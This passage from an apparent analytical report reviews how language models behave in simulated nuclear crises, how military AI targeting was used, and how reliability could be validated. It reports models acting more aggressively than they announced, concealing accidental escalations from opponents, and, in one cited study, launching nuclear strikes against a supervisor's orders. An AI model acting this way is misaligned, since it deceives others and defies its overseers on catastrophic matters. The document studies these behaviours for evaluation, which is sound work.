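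AI models can also behave differently as a conflict continues, even if nobody jams or deceives them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and scored how much civilian harm each model's chosen strikes risked. The average score rose 68%, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped early would have underestimated the models' tolerance for civilian casualties. The rise might reflect the worsening crisis more than the passage of time. All three models are also now old.

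Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* examined longer and more complicated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

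| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins leave out games in which a model played itself, while the nuclear percentages include them.

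Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of these games, compared with every game that had a deadline. In one 20-turn game, it chose a conventional offensive on turn 18 and a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19. Gemini had predicted another conventional attack, and anyone judging GPT-5.2 by its previous turn would probably have made the same mistake.

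Claude Sonnet 4 won 100% of its open-ended games but only 33% of its games with a deadline. Its own behaviour changed little, but its forecasts of what GPT-5.2 would do became unreliable. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and assumed GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright. Relying on an opponent's past behaviour had helped Claude in open-ended games but misled it near a deadline.

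Play reached the tactical nuclear level in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. Payne describes the 95% as games with tactical nuclear use. This may be an overstatement, because he counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats or final warnings in which no weapon is fired. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and signals.

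Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars began with accidents, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and limited nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini started the only strategic nuclear war that a model chose deliberately.

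The risk of these accidents also compounds with repeated actions. If each nuclear-level action carries a 10% chance of an accident, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one. A single-turn test of the same model would usually include no accidents.

The effect of the deadlines is uncertain because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which concerned an alliance or a shift in power between the two states. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another they were told to consider all options. Those instructions could have caused the escalation even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines. The best support for this argument comes from a contest over mineral deposits,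 where the instructions did not suggest nuclear war. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in that contest, and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover".

The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference, a change at least as large as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time, as would one at least as large as Claude's. Easier opponents may explain part of GPT-5.2's improvement, since it faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight deadline games but only one of its four open-ended ones. They cannot explain why GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three with deadlines.

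A more basic problem is that the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further on each turn, so a high win rate partly measures willingness to escalate. A real government might regard GPT-5.2's restraint as better strategy. The change in its behaviour is more informative than the change in its wins. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would show how much of that change time pressure caused. Newer models have replaced all three players and would need the same test. Real campaigns also have deadlines, such as the start of winter or an agreed ceasefire, and a trial with no end date could miss what a model does as a deadline approaches.

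### The 2026 campaign against Iran

AI helped to select targets for more than a month in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign included 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

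These figures show that the system could support a very large operation for weeks, but they don't measure how often the targets were wrong. The article contains no error rate for the campaign, either overall or by week, and each percentage point of error would amount to 130 of the 13,000 strikes. It also does not include the number of strikes that began with an AI recommendation, or the number of recommendations people rejected.

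The most recent public test data that the article cites for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The 40% error rate can't be assumed to apply to the strikes on Iran, because the software may have improved greatly in two years, people review its output, and many targets in a planned campaign are buildings whose location is already known. The test also measured object recognition, so it is little help in judging how well Claude ranked targets. According to War on the Rocks, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

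The campaign included enough strikes to detect a change in accuracy. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, analysts would need to review about 1,140 strikes from an early period and as many from a later one, which is less than four days of strikes from each at the average pace. Establishing what each strike hit would be harder, because investigators may be unable to visit the site and images may not show who was inside a building.

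Analysts would also have to separate several possible causes of any rise in the error rate. Air forces often strike fixed sites such as airfields early in a war and spend more time later on mobile launchers, which are harder to identify. The overall error rate could then rise even if the tool, the crews and the enemy's methods stayed the same. To compare similar strikes, analysts would need to know the type of target, the source of the recommendation, the crew's changes to it and the software version for every strike.

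The model version matters because a 38-day campaign is longer than the 30 days that the Pentagon's AI strategy allows for fielding a new commercial model, so a force could begin with one model and finish with another. A careful record of the first two weeks might therefore describe a different system from the one that selected targets in the last two. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to evaluate generative AI independently at the scale it needs, and that Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025.

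## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons decisions

One of the three launchers on the weapon-matching tool's list might carry a nuclear warhead. If the tool treats it as an ordinary launcher and a crew destroys it, the enemy may believe that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. The force can't undo this mistake the way it can make up for a missed target by striking again the next day.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). AI can still influence those decisions through the warnings, assessments and options that decision-makers receive.

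There are almost no real cases to test such advice against. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in August 1945, when no other country had them. Much of the later evidence comes from near misses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the best-known one, from September 1983, when Soviet computers reported five American missiles on their way. Procedure required the officer in charge of reporting launches, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to notify his leaders. Instead, he correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. One case can't show how often officers in his position would be right.

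Rare events also make good test scores misleading. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. It would score 99.995% on a test with equal numbers of attack days and quiet days. But if a real attack comes on one day in a million, about 99% of the system's alarms are false. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 10,000, about half would still be false. Re-weighting the test results would correct the score only if someone knew the daily chance of attack, and there is no record of past attacks to estimate it from.

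Specialists also disagree about what counts as an error. A system that never recommended a nuclear threat could not start a war by making one, but some strategists would say it invited attack by making deterrence less credible. Jensen and colleagues cite such disagreement as their reason for not collecting expert answers to compare with AI models' answers.

### What a test without failures can show

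Suppose testers agree on one kind of failure, such as recommending a nuclear strike in response to a false alarm, and see none in *n* trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

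*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4 never reached strategic nuclear war in 14 appearances. Payne thinks it had learned to stop just short of that level. He may be right, but a model that reached strategic nuclear war in 10% of its games would still have a 23% chance of avoiding it in 14 games. With no cases in 14 appearances, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on Claude's rate is 19%. Claude played both sides in one game, so the appearances come from only 13 games, and counting games instead raises the limit to 21%.

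Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total. Every trial also has to resemble the crises in which a government would use the system.

People have not passed such a test either. The last nuclear attack was 81 years ago, and if each year counts as an independent trial, that record is consistent with a rate of up to 3.6% a year. An AI adviser might therefore improve on people without coming near one in a million. But nobody could show that it had, because nobody knows the human rate.

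### Testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a first failure.

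Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that seldom receive inputs and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs more than a million years of testing, while one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. An AI adviser that leaders consult only in a nuclear crisis seems closer to the second case. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than producing it. An expert who spent five minutes on each of three million answers would need about 125 working years, and other experts might still disagree with the judgments.

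Past success adds little confidence that a system will keep working. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one. They also show data from the testing of a command and control system, in which engineers fixed faults as they appeared. A nearly twelvefold increase in total test time raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold, because the engineers found the frequent faults first and the rare ones remained.

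Computers have since become much faster. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark already contains about 380,000 answers, and three million would be only about eight times that number. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation can make very long tests feasible, but note that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether answers are marked correctly. Three million runs of the same few dozen scenarios would still show little about how a model would behave in a different crisis.

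None of this rules out demonstrating high reliability for some software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They note that a program that protects a nuclear reactor may be only a few lines long. Engineers can examine such a program line by line, which they can't do with a language model that interprets an enemy's intentions.

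Another idea is to ask several systems and follow the majority. Suppose each of three AI models gives disastrous advice in one crisis out of 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together in about three crises out of a million. But if a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as the same misleading documents in their training data, they will fail together in at least 100 out of a million. A test of 1,000 crises would probably show no joint failure in either case. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

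### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI published the largest public test of language models on nuclear policy. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, based partly on scholarship and records of past crises. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

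The questions cover four subjects. Proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

| Subject | What the model had to recommend | Scenarios | Pairs of models that differed significantly | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | How far to escalate in a crisis or war | 76 | 27 of 28 | 43% |
| Arms control | Whether to cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons | 25 | 10 of 28 | 65% |
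| Non-proliferation | How strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme | 25 | 5 of 28 | 63% |
| Proliferation | Whether to pursue nuclear weapons | 25 | 0 of 28 | 99% |

In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the answers cover only 76 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible crises and the test conditions stayed the same, Claude might still recommend nuclear use at least once in up to 3.9% of similar crises.

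The models' behaviour did not carry over well from one nuclear subject to another. Claude was among the least forceful in escalation, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, yet only GLM was among the most forceful in escalation. In proliferation, nearly every answer was against acquiring nuclear weapons, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal differences. The other three subjects had a third as many scenarios as escalation, which makes differences between models harder to detect.

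A single answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend next time. On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share was 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a prompt, a tester who runs the prompt once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who runs it five times has a 33% chance. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

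The rate of nuclear recommendations depended more on which country the models were advising than on the added pressure. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest rate. An earlier benchmark by the same two organisations covered foreign policy in general, and in it models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States than to China, Russia or India. That general result was a poor guide to nuclear escalation, although the two tests used different models as well as different questions.

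Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, and some may be sensible because nuclear strategies differ. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a model advising Pakistan may be following that policy. The researchers read a smaller set of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

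The added pressure was one sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When it mentioned a tactical strike, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly. The results therefore show little sign that the models distinguish a battlefield strike from one on an enemy's homeland, a distinction that matters greatly to a government.

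The fixed list of answers may have caused some of the effects. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation under certain conditions, so the original test may have recorded some willingness to negotiate as refusal. The escalation results seem less affected by the fixed list, because most of the alternatives that models wrote were close to a listed option, and only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects included anything nuclear.

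Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. Their review makes it more likely that the questions are realistic, but it doesn't establish which answers are good. The test used only English, and newer models have since replaced several of the eight tested.

### Asking in another language

The language of the prompt can completely change a model's answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The model advises one of two invented countries competing for a resource, and only that country has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds, the model chooses the last move. A nuclear launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt states that the country's leaders expect to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics.

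Touchent varied how much the model's side needed the launch. In one version the side was losing badly, in another it was level with its opponent, and in a third it was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Each model faced each version 30 times in each language. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of three models launched.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
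|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Japanese lowered the launch rate in several cases, but other languages sometimes raised it. A smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, launched in no more than a third of runs in any situation or language. The remaining five models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched in most runs whatever the language. Where a model never launched in 30 runs, its true launch rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

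A second experiment varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. Touchent told Claude Sonnet, in the version where it was far ahead, to do all its analysis in either English or Japanese. With an English question, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese question, the rates were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. A faulty translation of the question can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both sets of runs used the same English question.

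Claude's launch rate in English was 40% before Touchent added the one-sentence instruction about how to reason. The instruction more than doubled that rate without changing the crisis.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. This fits the models' explanations, which used moral terms in 80% of the Japanese runs of this kind and 43% of the English ones. In English, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent's suggestion is plausible but unproven, because the reasoning and the decision came from the same process and either could have shaped the other.

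French and British staff officers in a military alliance could put the same question to the same model, each in their own language, and receive different advice. A tester who had worked only in English would not discover this, and testing in one more language would not establish how the model behaves in a third.

### Single questions and long games

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The results describe moves in a game, and a real staff that asked directly might get a refusal instead. The same model can look peaceful or reckless depending on how the test presents the decision, as the results for GPT-5.2 show.

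| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country, with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against a side without nuclear weapons, with 11 options | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed opponent, with 30 options | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one |

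These results do not show that long games make models more warlike than single questions do. Touchent's test, which produced the highest rates, also asks for a single decision. Its rules reward a launch and remove every danger of launching, whereas Jensen and colleagues did not tell models which outcome would count as winning. The games in *AI Arms and Influence* differ from both tests in scenarios, options and scoring, as well as in length.

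Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games, and a model with an 8% chance would do so in 74%. This calculation treats turns as independent, but each side reacts to what the other has just done.

Games can also measure behaviour that a test with one question and one answer can't, because such a test gives the model nobody to mislead and no reputation to exploit. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once a game reached the nuclear levels, at least 60% of the model's actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

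How abstract a test is may also affect escalation. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human toll of war. Touchent's results are consistent with this, but the short scenarios of Jensen and colleagues are also abstract and led to very little nuclear use. To find the cause of this difference, researchers would need to give the same models the same crisis and options, once as a single question and once as a game.

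### Attempts to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can increase escalation, others might reduce it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested two kinds of change in the 14-day wargame with eight imaginary countries. One was lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The other was adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

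| Change | Reduction in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

These are large effects for changes any user could make. The researchers, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one small model, Mistral-7B, in one scenario that began peacefully. They chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, but a stronger model may respond differently to the same instruction.

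The results for nuclear weapons are particularly limited. The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations, and none when instructed to consider de-escalation. If all six came from two of the simulations, a fall to zero would happen by chance about one time in nine. Ten simulations without a nuclear action are also consistent with a true rate of one simulation in four.

The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model could lower its escalation score by giving in to every demand, which a government would not accept. Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give its most probable answer, which helps only if that answer is restrained. If a model usually recommends a nuclear threat in a given crisis, a lower temperature could make it recommend the threat more often.

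Asking a model to think more does not always help either. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12 models discussed by Fujimoto and Benz, found that stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions and that some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. In Touchent's experiment, there were many more launches with the instruction to analyse the problem in English. The successful instructions in the wargame told the model to think about particular risks, so the content of the extra reasoning probably matters more than the amount.

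### Chemical and biological weapons

No published test appears to measure how AI systems advise commanders on chemical or biological weapons. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their war scenarios concern radiological and nuclear weapons, and their chemical and biological scenarios are set in a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz write that most escalation experiments have concerned nuclear weapons, and that similar results for chemical and biological weapons would not surprise them. That is a reasonable guess, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

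There are good reasons to doubt that nuclear results would carry over to decisions about chemical and biological weapons. International treaties ban these weapons, so a government that complies has none to threaten or use. It must decide how to protect its forces and how to respond to a chemical or biological attack. The five options in the nuclear benchmark don't cover protection, and they cover the response only as a choice of how much force to threaten or use.

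The evidence also differs between missile and biological attacks. A missile launch has a place of origin, but a disease outbreak may be natural, accidental or deliberate, and investigators may need weeks to find out which. Advice to wait could therefore be wise in a suspected biological attack, even though it could be dangerous in a suspected missile attack. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of an AI system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak. If commanders relied on it alone, its mistakes would affect every later decision, including whether to retaliate.

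Existing measures of escalation also fit chemical and biological weapons poorly. Jensen and colleagues took part of their scale from a database of disputes between states that classes a threat to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons as an ordinary threat of force, one level below a nuclear alert. A government facing such a threat might consider it more serious than a nuclear alert. Adapting a test about nuclear weapons to cover biological ones would therefore require a new set of options and a new way to score them.

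Some chemical and biological weapons decisions should be easier to test than nuclear ones. When a sensor reports a chemical attack, for example, a commander must decide whether to order troops into protective suits, which slow them down. The report is either true or false, so testers can repeat the problem thousands of times in exercises and count both missed attacks and needless orders. A good score would be evidence that an AI system can help protect troops, but not that it can judge whether a government should retaliate.

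## What validation would justify extrapolation

Validating a model or a test means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for a particular purpose. A simulator good enough to train pilots may be far too crude to estimate losses in a war. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) therefore requires US forces to accredit, or officially approve, each simulation "for a specific intended use". A validation programme for the weapon-matching tool can likewise begin by stating what crews will use it for.

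### A claim narrow enough to test

"The tool gives commanders an advantage in war" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that trained crews using version 3 of the tool make good decisions at least 90% of the time when choosing air- and sea-launched weapons against mobile missile launchers in the first 14 days of a conventional war. This claim excludes cyber operations, launchers that may carry nuclear warheads, and the decision whether to strike at all, which can't be scored against established correct answers.

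Richard and colleagues call such a limit a bounded mission envelope. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers state the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and draw test scenarios from that range. They admit that a war is harder to describe in advance than driving conditions, partly because the enemy adapts. Crews therefore also need a fallback procedure, such as choosing weapons by hand, for when conditions no longer match the claim, and they need to practise it.

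Testers can extend a 14-day claim as they collect evidence. Stating a wider claim before then would not make the tool reliable for longer, though a commander may object that 14 days is of little use in a war that could last for months.

### Predicting a result before measuring it

The best way to check an extrapolation method is to use it to predict a result that will soon be known. Testers measure performance at two or more durations, record a prediction for a longer one, and then run the longer test.

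Suppose crews make good decisions 96% of the time on the first day of an exercise and 94% on the third. Fatigue might be lowering that rate by one percentage point a day. Or the crews might be adapting, so that the rate falls by two points each time the number of days triples. Both explanations fit the two results exactly, but the first predicts 83% on day 14 and the second predicts 91%. Only the second would meet the claimed 90%.

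On day 7 the predictions are still close, at 90% and 92.5%, and testers would need about 2,000 independent decisions to get a margin of error half the size of the gap between them. On day 14 they would need only about 260. The longer trial costs more per day, but it makes it much easier for testers to tell which explanation is wrong.

A useful prediction gives a range narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. Suppose testers predict that crews will score 87% to 95%, but they score only 70%. At least one assumption behind the extrapolation must be wrong, but testers can't tell which from the score alone. The force may have run out of long-range missiles on day 10, or the opposing players may have started using decoys. Testers can separate these causes only if they have recorded missile stocks, sleep, software changes and enemy tactics throughout. A score above the range, such as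 99%, also needs an explanation, because the enemy may have had no difficult targets left.

After a failure, testers can revise their explanation until it fits the 70% result, but because they fitted it to that result, it still has to predict the result of another trial. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies this principle to simulations. It has testers repeatedly predict a result, test it live and refine the model, and it forbids them to validate a model with the data they used to create, fit or train it.

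Testers can predict the effect of a larger force in the same way. Suppose three targeting cells share a theatre, and 3% of their missiles go to launchers that another cell has already destroyed. With nine cells, each has eight others that might hit its targets first instead of two, which is four times as many, so testers might predict 12%. If the exercise confirms this, they have evidence for using the tool in a larger headquarters, but not for using it to set war aims, because adding cells doesn't test that.

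### Spreading trials across environments

Testers also have to choose where to hold the trials. Using one range throughout is cheapest, but the tool may do unusually well or badly there. There are only five domains, but each includes several environments. The sea, for example, includes coastal waters and open ocean.

Suppose each run earns a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of launchers for which the crew chose a suitable weapon. Scores differ between environments and also between runs in the same environment. Let the variance be 0.04 in both cases, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.20 from the average. If testers divide *N* runs equally among *k* environments, the standard error of their average score, meaning its typical distance from the true average across all environments, is:

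√(0.04/*k* + 0.04/*N*)

| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |

All four designs use 100 runs. In a single environment, even a million runs would leave the standard error at 0.20. The testers would not notice, because runs in one environment show only how much results vary from run to run. With 100 runs, they would calculate a standard error of √(0.04/100), or 0.02, a tenth of the true figure.

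Even if setting up each environment costs as much as 20 runs, the budget for one environment with 100 runs, including set-up, would cover five environments with four runs each. This would cut the standard error from 0.20 to 0.10, with 20 runs in total instead of 100.

The formula is valid only if the tested environments represent those of the campaign, as a random sample would. If testers choose the ten environments with the best ranges and the cleanest data, the average may be too high, and the standard error won't reflect that bias. The campaign may also take place in a single environment that nobody tested. Even after the ten-environment trial, the standard error for predicting the score there is about 0.21, because a single environment's score can differ from the average however precisely the average is known.

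The equal variances are also invented. If environments hardly differ, testing at one range is enough, but testers can find that out only by testing at several. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction for simulations, where more samples reduce random error but not systematic error.

### Models, past operations and shadow trials

No force can afford a live exercise for every combination of environment, duration and enemy. *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* (Bowden and Williams, 2013) describes how analysts for the Australian Army combine cheaper methods. Equations show cause and effect most clearly but leave out most of reality. Real operations include everything, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result. The analysts therefore start with past operations or wargames to find out what matters, use simulations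 and equations to isolate causes, and then return to the more realistic methods to check the answer.

In 2003 they compared ten combinations of mortars and artillery in this way, and the results changed several projects in Australia's defence plan. The study covered four fire missions, but only one brigade plan on one set of terrain. A later study began with three types of terrain but kept only the most dangerous one, for lack of resources. Bowden and Williams name the narrow range of environments as a main weakness of both studies, so even analysts who understand the problem may lack the means to avoid it.

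For the weapon-matching tool, a wargame might show that the enemy would hide launchers in towns. A simulation could vary how many are hidden there, and a simple equation could estimate how many missiles the force would use. If the simulation and the equation give different figures for the stock left on day 14, at least one contains a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may use the same wrong hit probability. The links between models also need checking. Two sound models will give a wrong result together if one counts a damaged launcher as out of action and the next counts it as able to fire.

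The manual also allows testers to use data from combat. They could give the tool only what a headquarters knew on each morning of a past campaign and compare its estimates with what happened. The records must not be in the AI model's training data, since its estimates might then reflect how the campaign ended. Records also show only how well the commander's chosen weapon worked, so if the tool recommends a different one, nobody knows what it would have achieved. Past operations are therefore better for checking estimates, such as how many missiles a week of strikes uses, than for checking recommendations.

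A shadow trial avoids some of these problems. The tool receives the same live information as a working staff and produces recommendations, but nobody acts on them. Suppose the tool and the staff choose the same weapon for 1,800 of 2,000 targets. Experts can then judge the 200 disagreements without knowing which choice came from the tool. They can also check 100 of the agreements in case both were wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing these 300 cases takes 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 2,000.

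A shadow trial uses real data at a real pace, but it can't show how the staff would behave if they had the AI's advice, or how the enemy would respond if the staff acted on it. Testers need an exercise to observe the staff's behavior and an adaptive opponent to test the enemy's response.

### What wargames can validate

A wargame can provide such an opponent, but winning a game doesn't validate a decision. According to Ellison and Shepherd (2024), *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?*, the validity of a game's insights depends mainly on whether the players' decisions faithfully reflect their understanding of the situation. A sound decision can fail because of a dice roll. Consistency between players doesn't validate a decision either, since players with different experience may reasonably choose differently, and two players may make the same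 choice for different reasons.

This standard suits games meant to study how people think. Tests of the weapon-matching tool need a different standard because they measure what happens when crews use it. A wargame can measure some of this well, such as the share of planted errors a crew catches under pressure. If the opposing players defeat the tool with cheap decoys, one game is enough to show that the weakness exists.

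Even twenty games can't show how likely a real enemy is to find a weakness found in play, or that a winning strategy would win a war. The outcome depends partly on the rules and on how committed the players are. Ellison and Shepherd warn that players may try to beat the rules instead of pursuing their side's aims, and that unequal experience or effort between teams can bias the results. Asking players to write down their reasons before they learn the outcome would help organisers recognise decisions that make sense only inside the game.

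Replacing human opponents with AI makes it practical to repeat a game thousands of times, but the results then depend on whether the AI behaves like a real enemy, which must be validated separately. Ellison and Shepherd conclude that AI can play only a supporting role in games meant to assess or improve human decision-making.

### Ten narrower claims

If the weapon-matching tool becomes an agent that remembers earlier work and delegates tasks to other agents, an average score is no longer enough. Richard and colleagues propose ten separate claims that testers could support with evidence. The examples apply these claims to the tool.

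| Claim | Example for the weapon-matching tool |
|---|---|
| Mission envelope | Crews can rely on the tool for the stated targets, weapons and length of campaign. |
| Correct steps | Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final pairing looks right, such as one based on a month-old image. |
| Enforceable limits | Separate software blocks any strike request that lacks an officer's approval. |
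| Detecting change | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. |
| Diagnosing change | Testers can trace a change to its cause, such as a false report in memory, and judge whether the change was justified. |
| Correction | When an officer deletes the false report, every plan that relied on it changes in time. |
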